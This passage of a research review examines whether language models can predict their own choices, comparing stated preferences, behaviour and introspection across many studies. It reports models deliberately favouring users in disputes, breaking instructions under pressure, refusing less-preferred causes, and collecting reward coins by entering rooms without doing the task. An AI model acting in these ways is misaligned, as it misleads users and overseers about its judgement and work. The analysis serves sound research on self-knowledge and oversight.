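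Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a new copy of themselves. When the models were asked what they would have decided without knowing race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool 35 per cent of the time and Qwen 8 per cent. Their prompts to the copy rarely or never mentioned race or gender outright, but 18 per cent of GPT-4.1's prompts and 65 per cent of Qwen's contained "he" or "she".

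To see what the models would do with a reliable answer, the researchers properly removed both facts from the prompt, gave it to the copy, and showed the models the copy's response. The models mostly adopted that response. Their answers came closer to the target choices than with any other method, and no significant bias towards any group remained.

A model that asks a new copy of itself isn't predicting its own choice, because the copy makes the choice and the model only reports it. But the result helps to explain the earlier failure. A model could predict wrongly because it doesn't know what it would have chosen, or because it knows and gives a different answer. The models mostly reported the copy's choice correctly, so the main problem seems to be that they don't know what they would choose.

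In a second experiment, two models judged 60 disputes between the user and someone else, such as one between flatmates over the washing-up. Both usually sided with the user, even when the prompt told them to answer as if they didn't know which party that was. When GPT-4.1 was given the verdict of a copy that didn't know which party was the user, it followed that verdict 83 per cent of the time if it favoured the user and 76 per cent if it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that some of the favouritism is deliberate. The difference is small, but it suggests that a model can have the right prediction available and still not give it.

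### How far the failure extends

GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are much less capable than current models, and they had to answer in one word without reasoning first. Newer work suggests the problem remains, though some models do better.

*Would this change your answer?* tested Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on posts in which people ask whether they have behaved badly. The user added an opinion, the model gave its verdict, and the researchers then asked the model whether its verdict would change without the opinion. The verdict would have changed in half of the cases. Before training on such questions, the smaller model always said "yes" and the larger one always said "no", so neither could tell the cases apart. After training, the smaller model said "yes" in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it hadn't. The larger model still said "yes"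 in only 11 per cent of the cases where it had.

Making a prediction in writing first doesn't necessarily help. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes a task in which models look for the smallest change to a case, such as the details of a house for sale, that would change their decision about it. One version of the prompt told them to imagine seeing the altered case in a new context and predict their response. The models did so, but the overall results hardly changed. They mostly reasoned about houses, for example that a larger one would cost more, rather than about how they would judge the altered case.

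*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It has models speak for characters who lack some of the information in the prompt, such as a character who hears a sentence in Spanish without knowing the language. Eleven open-weight models used information the character lacked in most of their replies, although most of these models could correctly say what the character had perceived. Most of the six proprietary models kept that information out. Playing such a character requires a model to leave out information it has, as predicting its own choice does, though the two tasks differ.

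### Same information, different information

The models in Hung's study could see the options when they predicted their choices, and they seemed to have no relevant information that they wouldn't also have when choosing. In Christian and Mazor's study, the models had information that they would not have had when making the target choice. This difference could explain why Hung found near-perfect agreement while Christian and Mazor found large errors.

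A researcher might ask a model whether it would choose to write a ghost story or convert 200 temperatures. The model can answer by comparing the tasks and naming the one it prefers. That comparison is not enough if the user has already said they hope the model will do the conversions, and the researcher asks which task it would have chosen without hearing that. The user's wish may affect the comparison, so the model has to work out how much and correct for it, and it may correct too little or too much.

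The two studies also differ in that Hung used newer models with reasoning on and compared average rankings, while Christian and Mazor used older models without reasoning and measured the error in each scenario. An experiment could isolate the effect of the extra information by giving the same models the same pairs of tasks, with and without the user's wish in the prompt, and always asking them to predict the choice they would make without the wish. If accuracy fell only when the wish was present, the extra information would be the cause. If accuracy was already low without it, Hung's 0.99 would be due more to averaging than to accurate predictions of individual choices.

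## Whether stated and chosen preferences show up in conduct

A model may correctly predict that it will pick the ghost story over the temperature conversions, but this doesn't show whether it refuses conversions more often, does them less carefully or steers conversations towards fiction. Blandfort and Pawar list some earlier studies that found persistent gaps between what models state and what they do, and others that found stated preferences predict behaviour in particular settings. The studies differ considerably in what they count as a stated preference and as behaviour, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

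### From general principles to particular cases

Gu and colleagues wrote 23 questions about general principles and asked each in ten paraphrases. They compared how often a model endorsed a principle with how often its choices in concrete scenarios followed it. The two rates differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

These averages probably overstate the inconsistency. An absolute difference can't be negative, so sampling error raises the average even where the scenario has no effect. Also, some of the principles don't conflict with the choices. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and it made a car swerve into one person to spare five, but not into two. That counted as a deviation, although the principle only covered sacrificing one.

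Another question asked whether people put looks ahead of money when choosing a partner, which concerns people in general rather than the model's own values. GPT-4.1 said they do. It then chose the better-looking partner when playing a man called Peter, but the richer one when playing a woman called Kate. The two prompts differed only in the names and genders, yet the model justified Kate's choice by compatibility and didn't mention gender. A model that overlooks what swayed its choice may also fail to account for it when predicting what it will choose.

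Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions, so Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

### When models can decline to choose

How a study treats neutral answers can change its result completely. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan and colleagues tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The models compared the values in pairs, which gave a stated ranking. They then chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the rejected one, which gave a second ranking. The experiment had three versions:

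| Comparing values | Choosing in dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick | Must pick | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must pick | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

When a model has to choose between creativity and adaptability, an arbitrary pick counts as much as a firm priority. Models that were allowed to answer neutrally did so in 48 to 100 per cent of these comparisons, depending on the model, and neutral answers don't count towards either ranking. The remaining comparisons are mostly ones where the model has a clear priority, which is more likely to show up in its choices.

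Neutral answers remove too much of the data from the dilemmas. Some Mistral models were neutral in nearly all the dilemmas. If a model decides only 60 of the 3,000 dilemmas, and each involves four values, then each of the 16 values has about 15 wins and losses combined. Two values with true win rates of 55 and 45 per cent would then be ranked in the wrong order about three times in ten. With all 3,000 choices, this mistake would almost never happen.

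Noise of this kind pulls correlations towards zero, and some will fall below zero by chance. Selection could lower them further if a model takes a side only in extreme dilemmas, such as whether to lie to save a life. A model that ranks truthfulness first but lies in those cases would then choose against truthfulness in most of the dilemmas that are counted. This explanation is a conjecture, but it shows how a negative correlation could arise without the model contradicting itself.

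The correlation of 0.7 isn't the true figure either, because the stated ranking behind it uses only comparisons where the model picked an option. Self-prediction tests would be better if they allowed "it depends" in both the prediction and the target choice and scored it like any other answer, since a model can accurately predict that it will decline to choose.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking and told it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. A few models' choices then matched their rankings more closely, but many models' choices matched less closely, and this happened consistently with the Claude models. The models may have classified which values an action served differently from the researchers. Even so, a model that predicts its choices from its stated values will probably often be wrong.

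### Advice, refusals and effort

A dilemma in a prompt is still a question about what to choose. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, looked for preferences in how models help users. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, first had five unnamed frontier models choose between 72 entities to which a user might donate, covering all 2,556 pairs. They then compared the resulting rankings with what the models did in separate contexts:

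| Task | Relationship with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Recommend one of two entities for a donation | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Divide $100,000 among 36 entities | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Recommend an entity, with refusals counted | More refusals for less-preferred entities, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answer reading questions to win money for an entity | Higher accuracy for preferred entities in two models; the opposite in one; no clear effect in two |
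| Complete tasks with software tools to benefit an entity | No significant effect in any model |

The advice results are less surprising than they look, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" involve almost the same comparison, and a model can answer both in the same way. Models were also told in the prompt that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own preferences. Still, the advice matters more than an answer to a questionnaire because a user might act on it.

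Refusals are better evidence because they link a preference to behaviour other than choosing between options. The preference still may not cause the refusals. A model could disfavour a controversial organisation but refuse because of the caution its developer trained into it. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational.

The reasons the models gave for refusing didn't reliably explain their refusals. On the reading test, one model was more likely to say that helping would be cheating when the money would go to an entity it liked less. The competition was the same whichever entity would get the money, so the model's preference seems to explain the difference better than a rule against cheating does.

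The reading test also shows why a high correlation can be misleading. One model's accuracy correlated with preference at 0.64, but rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least-preferred entities to 89.5 per cent for the most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation is high because the effect, though tiny, was fairly consistent across the 72 entities.

The tool-using tasks could not have detected an effect that small. On Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, each model made 400 attempts for its five favourite entities and 400 for its five least favourite. Sampling error alone could easily produce a gap of several percentage points, so these tests rule out only a large effect.

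### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model try harder

People usually work harder for things they want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models do too. They had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, and fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices correctly, so the models' preferences looked coherent by the usual standard.

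The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers gave each model the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which of the two texts was better, without knowing which outcome went with each.

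| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes had no detectable effect, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before writing the essays helped. The appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better. Harmful plans led to worse work, so the models also took the sponsor's plans into account.

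Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't work as incentives, and that apparently misaligned ones are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion is well supported for these models and tasks, although the confidence interval, from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, doesn't rule out an effect as small as the one on the reading test. The second needs more evidence. Slama and colleagues' results suggest that a preference could affect what a model recommends or refuses without affecting how well it writes. *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports that models try to end experiences that count as bad for them by its measures, which a writing competition can't detect either.

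Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and they treat the worse writing as a response to harm in general. But a model would presumably rank those causes very low if asked. So the result might mean that strong aversions affect the quality of a model's work while ordinary preferences don't.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reach a much more positive conclusion in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. In separate contexts, they told the models to choose one of two tasks and do it, but stopped the output after the choice, so the models never did the task. When a model chose the same task on both of two runs, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other.

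The models could tell the tasks apart, but the ratings left much of the choice unexplained. Nahum and colleagues report regression coefficients above 0.016 for every model. If these are in log-odds per point, as is usual for a two-way choice, a model with a coefficient near 0.016 would choose a task rated 50 points higher than the alternative about 69 per cent of the time.

Ratings also correlated with the quality of the finished work (0.33 on average), but this comparison was between different tasks. Models gave low ratings to exhausting tasks such as counting to a billion, which they also couldn't complete. A motivation rating may therefore be partly a forecast of how well the task will go. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only what it would achieve.

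In another experiment, Nahum and colleagues kept the task the same and added a sentence to the prompt. Telling a model that the task was probably too difficult and not worth much effort made it write less and do worse. Promising a $1,000 reward raised its reported motivation and made it more likely to choose that task over another. But the prompts meant to motivate models had mixed effects on effort and performance.

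The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. In both, models respond to instructions about how hard to try, but attractive rewards don't reliably improve their work. Nahum and colleagues show that a model's statement about a task can predict whether it will choose that task, and Zhou and Ackerman show that a model can consistently choose an outcome without working harder for it.

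### Following stated interests through four rooms

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let models act on their interests over a longer period. They asked Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 what they would like to talk about, and collected 300 answers from each. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness. Sonnet 3.7 mentioned AI, creativity and language, and its answers depended more on how the question was worded.

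Each model then explored a virtual environment with four rooms of 20 letters. One room had letters about the model's stated interests. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could move between rooms, read and reply to letters, or wait.

In some sessions, entering a room began to cost coins after the model had read four letters. The favourite room cost 20 coins and the room with criticism cost 2. In others, entry earned coins, with 2 for the favourite room and 20 for criticism. Each model had ten sessions under each set of rules. The table gives the share of letters that it read in its favourite room:

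| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Criticism pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 19% |

A model that ignored the topics would read about 25 per cent of its letters in each room. Without coins, stated interests therefore predicted what Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read, but not what Sonnet 3.7 read. When criticism paid most, both Sonnet models read more letters there than in their favourite room. Opus 4 still read slightly more in its favourite room, averaging 3.6 letters to 3.3.

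Tagliabue and Dung argue that 25 per cent still indicates a strong preference when the favourite room costs ten times as much as the cheapest. That seems too generous, because paying a high price is weak evidence of a preference if the model gives up nothing useful by paying it. Models began with 200 coins, which they could spend only on entering rooms. One payment let a model read as many letters in a room as it liked, and Opus 4 usually finished with well over 100 coins.

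The shares also include the four letters that a model read before the coins mattered. Sonnet 4 read an average of 10.1 letters in the sessions with rewards, 2.5 of them in its favourite room. If it read the first four as it did without coins, about 2.2 of those were in its favourite room. It then read 0.3 of the remaining 6.1 letters there, or about 5 per cent. The same calculation for Opus 4 gives 27 per cent. On this estimate, rewards almost stopped Sonnet 4 from reading in its favourite room and reduced Opus 4's share to near chance.

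However, models earned coins for entering a room, whether or not they read its letters. In some sessions, they went in and out of the room with criticism just to collect coins. Sonnet 3.7 earned an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes this way. Models doing this weren't reading the letters, so they hadn't given up their favourite topic to read criticism. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge this weakness, but point out that the models responded differently. In one session, Opus 4 stopped visiting rooms and wrote about its own hypocrisy.

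### Value rankings in longer conversations

Researchers can also rank a model's values from its replies to ordinary requests, without asking it to compare values explicitly. In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) used 43,960 requests that each bring two values into conflict. In one, a volunteer on a criminal case asks how to recover deleted files. Graders had already scored how far each model's reply expressed each value. Hua and colleagues treated every request as a contest between its two values and fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking of 3,302 values for each model.

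The rankings predicted the winner of new contests 88.1 per cent of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4 per cent for o4-mini and 63.9 per cent for GPT-4o. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. For some models, then, even a ranking built from tens of thousands of replies is a weak predictor of the next reply.

Hua and colleagues had an AI agent test 20 pairs of values, four times each, in longer conversations with four models whose rankings predicted well. In all four models, the higher-ranked value won more often than chance, though less reliably in GPT-4.1-mini. One of the pairs was "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint". Dramatic craft scored 7.10 units higher in Grok-4's ranking and 1.73 units higher in GPT-4.1-mini's, so under the Bradley-Terry model it should win 99.9 and 85 per cent of the time, respectively. The researchers chose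 pairs with large expected differences, so the test doesn't show whether smaller differences would also appear in conversation.

Hua and colleagues tested whether preferences affect refusals by rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's favourite values, for example by giving Grok-4 an academic reason to help. Overall, this didn't make models more willing to comply. The one exception was Grok-4 on one of the two sets of questions, which could easily be chance, since they made several comparisons. They suggest that training creates something like hard rules about refusing, which override other values. If so, a model's preferences would predict its conduct only where no such rule applies. Slama and colleagues did find that refusals followed preferences when models were asked for donation advice, where a model is presumably freer to help or decline.

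The gap that Abels and colleagues found between measured preferences and play in strategic games persisted in the final round, when there are no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain it. When the researchers instead inferred a model's preferences and decision habits from its play in one game, they could generally predict its choices in another at least as well as by assuming it would play optimally. This suggests that a model's conduct in one setting may predict its conduct in a similar one better than a separate questionnaire does.

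### What a self-prediction is supposed to predict

Researchers might use a self-prediction to learn which values a model endorses, what it picks in a questionnaire, or how it behaves. Each purpose needs a different question and a different test:

| Target | Possible question | What success would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed values | "If someone asked whether privacy should take priority over creativity, what would you say?" | The prediction matches the model's answers in new contexts and several wordings, including "it depends" |
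| Questionnaire choices | "If you had to pick between these two outcomes, how often would you pick the first?" | Predicted rates match the model's choice rates pair by pair, in both orders |
| Conduct | "Out of 100 requests like this, how many would you refuse?" | Predicted rates match what the model does when it isn't answering questions about preferences |

Endorsed values may be the easiest to predict and the least useful as a guide to conduct. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models expressed strong commitment to following their instructions in every run, but broke those instructions under pressure in 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of runs. Even a perfect prediction of what the models said would not have identified the runs in which they broke their instructions.

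A model that correctly predicts its questionnaire choices may still not act on those preferences. Zhou and Ackerman's models could have correctly predicted that they would choose to save more lives, even though their writing was no better when more lives were at stake.

To predict its conduct accurately, a model may have to contradict its own preferences. Those seven models would have had to predict that a better outcome wouldn't improve their work. Sonnet 4 would have had to predict that it would read mostly about its favourite subjects when there was no reward, but spend more time on criticism of itself when that earned a larger reward.

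## Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

Suppose Sonnet 4 had correctly predicted that it would neglect its favourite room once the room with criticism offered a larger reward. Anyone who had watched a few earlier sessions could have predicted the same, so a correct answer wouldn't show that the model knew something about itself that an observer didn't. To test whether models have such knowledge, researchers train a second model on the first one's behaviour and compare how well the two models predict that behaviour.

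### Two models trained on one model's answers

The best-known version of this test, by Binder and colleagues, used twelve sets of prompts, six for training and six for testing. In the training sets, models continued Wikipedia sentences and lists of countries or colours, answered science questions, and made choices involving wealth or power. The test sets contained story sentences, lists of animals or words, exam questions, and choices involving short-term gain or self-preservation. Models had to predict the same features in both. For example, a model that had learned to predict the second letter of its Wikipedia completions had to predict the second letter of the next animal it would name.

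Researchers recorded a model's answers and then fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 examples. Each example paired a hypothetical question with the correct feature of the recorded answer. This raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on the test sets from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. A score below 50 per cent isn't necessarily poor, because a question about a letter or a word has many possible answers.

They also fine-tuned other models on the same kind and number of examples about the first model:

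| Model to predict | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of another model trained on its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| GPT-4 | 49.6% | 36.2% (GPT-4o) |

Llama beat GPT-4o by about 17 points at predicting Llama's behavior, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four models in the study, had an advantage of only 0.8 points at predicting itself.

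The trained models were also fairly well calibrated, which is surprising because their training examples contained only the most likely answer, not probabilities. When Llama predicted the second letter of the next animal, training lowered its average deviation from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. With cross-prediction training, the deviation was still 21.3 points.

### The questions closest to preferences

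Some of the questions come close to asking about preferences. In one training set, a company could raise its prices sharply, and the model either agreed to the increase or called it unfair to customers. It then had to predict whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. One test set contained choices between quick profit and long-term quality, so a model had to apply what it had learned from questions about wealth to a different kind of choice.

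Binder and colleagues show the accuracy for these questions only in charts. Their overall averages cannot replace those figures, because an average of 49.4 per cent would be no better than a coin flip on a question with two possible answers.

The calibration results are stronger evidence of a self-prediction advantage for letters and words than for anything resembling a preference. Llama had a clear advantage over the cross-trained model when it predicted its first word or second letter, but not when it predicted which of these options it would choose. This may be because most assistants would object to the price increase, so a second model can guess the answer without knowing much about Llama. GPT-4o's advantage was more consistent across the kinds of question.

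### Changing the behaviour and checking the predictions

Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour to see whether its predictions would change to match:

1. They took the version of GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict itself.
2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. None of these examples asked for a prediction.
3. The fine-tuning also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts, so they picked out those where its answer was now different.
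4. They asked the new version to predict its answers to these prompts, and compared the predictions with both its new answers and its old ones.

For example, if the model previously continued a list of countries with "Somalia" and now continues it with "China", the correct second letter changes from "o" to "h". The predictions matched the new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent. Results were similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5.

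With more than 1,000 of Claude's answers, models began to lose their ability to predict themselves at all. Binder and colleagues argue that another model with the same training data probably wouldn't change in the same way and so couldn't predict the new answers, but the experiment didn't include a second model to test this.

### Where the advantage disappears

The models failed to predict features of long responses such as stories, and on some shorter tasks they predicted themselves no better than another model did. In one such task, a model had to predict whether it would change its answer if the user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 50 per cent, but GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time.

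The training also did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. On a test of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, GPT-4o's score for predicting its own tokens rose from 26 to 41 per cent, but its scores on the other tasks didn't consistently improve. It also didn't get better at coordinating its answers with copies of itself.

Later studies disagree about whether the advantage is general. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for models predicting themselves after fine-tuning. Success seemed to depend at least as much on how capable the predictor was as on whether it was predicting itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's own explanations had an advantage even over explanations from stronger models in other families. Part of this advantage might come from the private reasoning that some models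 do before they answer, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in this way, also had an advantage.

### The similarity objection

Song and colleagues object that Llama may predict itself better than GPT-4o does simply because GPT-4o differs from Llama. After training on Llama's answers, GPT-4o still has many of its own habits, and it will probably rely on them when the training examples don't settle a question.

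They tested for this with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including copies that differed only in their random starting point. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". For each pair, they compared the probabilities a model gave the two sentences with its answers to questions about them.

Most models were accurate by both methods, but the methods often disagreed about individual pairs, with a kappa of only about 0.25. Song and colleagues then took the 294 pairs on which the models differed most and correlated every model's answers with every model's sentence probabilities. No correlation exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a copy with a different starting point. Once they accounted for how similar the models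 were, the correlation within a single model was, if anything, lower than expected.

Good models all agree when there is a correct answer, which could have hidden any advantage a model has in predicting itself. In a second experiment, the models therefore also chose the next word in nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct next word. A model's answers still didn't match its own probabilities better than expected from the similarity between models.

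These results show that a model's judgements about language are not reports of its own probabilities. The results are weaker evidence about self-prediction, because the prompts didn't ask the models what they would write. Someone who says that "whom" is correct in a sentence may still say "who" in conversation, and might correctly predict that they would. Song and colleagues also used models that had not been trained to predict themselves. Most of Binder and colleagues' models also failed without that training, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

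The objection still applies to the cross-prediction results in the table above. Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and differ in many ways, and training both on the same 30,000 examples doesn't remove those differences. A fairer test would be to train a near-copy of Llama on Llama's answers and check whether Llama still predicts them better than the copy does.

The behaviour-change experiment holds up better. The old and new versions of GPT-4o were near-copies, differing by only 1,000 training examples, yet the new version's predictions fitted its own answers better than they fitted the old version's. The model's predictions therefore changed when its behaviour did, which is what a preference researcher needs. This holds even if, as one could argue, the fit was better only because the new version is more similar to itself than to the old one, especially on prompts chosen because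 the answers differ.

### Self-modelling and introspection

Lindsey attributes the self-prediction advantage to a model's access to the concepts it has learned. He calls this ability self-modelling and distinguishes it from introspection, in which a model is aware of its own processing. People can often predict how they would finish a sentence by starting it in their heads, but they learn nothing from this about how their brains produce sentences.

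Lindsey counts a model's report about itself as introspection only if the report is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, and comes after the model has represented that state to itself. Suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating its network in a way that makes it say "love". The model may reply that it is thinking about love only because it began a natural answer and the stimulation supplied the last word. To introspect, it would have to register that it was having a thought about love before it said so. Models can also have separate mechanisms for answering questions about themselves. In one earlier study of a Claude model, the mechanism that recognised whether the model knew a name seemed to work separately from those that retrieved facts about the person.

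In his own experiments, he added a pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's network and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* offers a simpler explanation for this result, that the models may only have noticed something unusual. It added trials that left the network unchanged and used an ordinary prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When they could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, they still couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found that even a simple classifier could use a model's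 activity to locate such interference with 99.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.6 per cent for the model's own answers.

### What a classifier can learn from the words alone

In some experiments, researchers ask a model to report a quantity they have measured inside it. The model may be able to work out the answer from the prompt, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that it can read its own activity.

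*Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examines an experiment in which researchers divided sentences about everyday actions, some of them unethical, into two groups according to Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity as it read them. After being shown examples labelled by group, the model predicted the group of new sentences fairly well. In the re-examination, a simple classifier did as well as the model or better on the same task, using only the initial numerical codes for the words, before the network had processed them.

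In another check, the researchers shuffled the ethical labels, used them to find a pattern of activity, and based the groups on that pattern. The pattern was still really present in the model's activity, but it no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences. The model's accuracy at predicting the groups fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the larger group.

They also re-examined an experiment that is closer to predicting a choice. A model knows that Paris is the capital of France, but the prompt contains evidence for Rome, and researchers measure how strongly its internal activity favours each city. The model has to predict these strengths as one of three levels:

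| What the model predicts | Llama 3 70B | Classifier for Llama | Gemma 3 27B | Classifier for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of its own knowledge | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Strength of the false claim | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

The classifier's input was only the codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no indication that the prompt contained a false claim. Its success may reflect something as simple as how common the names are.

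This shows that the models didn't need to use their internal activity, though they may still have used it. The same control would be useful in preference research. If a classifier can learn to predict from the wording of two tasks which one a model will pick, the model's correct predictions of its own choices are not evidence that it has privileged access to its preferences.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* explains why this matters with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly say that they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. The paper argues that Comșa and Shanahan's definition would count the person's report as introspection.

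In one experiment, four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature setting was high or low. Whatever the setting, they nearly always answered "high" if the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if it had asked for a factual one. A second experiment used only clearly high and clearly low settings. The models did no better than chance, and the model that had written a sentence was no more accurate than another model reading it.

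Temperature is hard for a model to report, though, because the program applies it after the network has computed its scores. The network can infer the setting only from the text. A preference between two tasks does affect the scores, so asking about it is more promising.

### Predicting a verdict before reasoning

*Me, Myself, and π* tests models on four tasks without training them first. The models predict a particular word of their answer, identify which of several paraphrased prompts led to a text they wrote, write clues to help a new copy of themselves guess a secret word, and predict their verdict on an ethical dilemma.

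The researchers generated 750 dilemmas by combining six moral conflicts, such as loyalty against truth, with five relationships, five settings and five complications. They kept the 196 on which a panel of three language models disagreed strongly. Each model then went through every dilemma in three ways:

- It reasoned step by step and gave probabilities for the two actions. The average over ten runs served as its verdict.
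- It predicted, without reasoning, the probabilities that its future self would give after reasoning.
- It gave probabilities immediately, as a gut answer.

The gut answer is a useful control. If it matches the verdict as well as the prediction does, the model may just have given its current opinion as its prediction.

The researchers measured the distance between two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

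KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the verdict and q the prediction or gut answer. It is 0 when they match. For GPT-5.2, the predictions were much closer to the verdicts than the gut answers were. The study takes this as proof that the model already has access to what it will conclude.

But a model can lower its divergence just by being less confident. Suppose its verdict is 60 per cent for one action and 40 per cent for the other. A gut answer of 95 and 5 has a divergence of 0.56, while a prediction of 50 and 50 has a divergence of only 0.02, even though it contains no information about the verdict. If GPT-5.2's gut answers were more extreme than its verdicts, asking it to imagine careful reasoning might have improved its score just by making it less confident.

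The study also examined attention inside another model, Qwen3-32B, and the results are compatible with this. The model spread its attention over more of the dilemma when predicting its verdict than when giving a gut answer, and the researchers suggest this leads to a broader analysis. The model would then be thinking about the dilemma differently, which doesn't require any knowledge of itself.

Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but this advantage probably didn't extend to every task. One row of the results appears to give the average score for models predicting themselves. That score is about 6 points above the mean of the ten named models on dilemmas and about 2 points above it on word prediction, but 4 points below it on recognising prompts and 1 point below it on clues.

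The comparison did not control for similarity between models, and the other models had no training on the behaviour they were trying to predict. If they simply gave the answers they would choose themselves, self-prediction would show the same advantage. The choice of dilemmas would increase that advantage, because the researchers deliberately kept those on which the three panel models tended to disagree, and two of those models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were also among the models tested. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence than Binder and colleagues' that a model has information about itself that an equally informed observer lacks.

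### Reporting preferences that researchers put there

A model's account of its preferences is hard to check when nobody knows what those preferences are. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) solved this by training models to have arbitrary preferences and then asking the models about them.

They invented 100 decision-makers with familiar names, each of whom made one type of choice. Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave each decision-maker a random weight from −100 to +100 for each attribute. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher value of

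ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅,

where each ω is a weight and each o is how much of that attribute the option has.

As a simplified example with two attributes, suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of +70 and quiet surroundings a weight of −40. A condo with 0.9 for light and 0.8 for quiet scores 63 − 32 = 31, and a darker, noisier one with 0.3 and 0.1 scores 21 − 4 = 17, so Macbeth chooses the first. Because the weights are random, he is as likely to dislike light as to like it, so common sense about condos doesn't help predict his choices.

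The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in total. The training examples did not include the weights. The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and estimated the model's weights from those choices. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had worked.

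Finally, in separate contexts, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and state how heavily they were weighing each attribute:

| Reports compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
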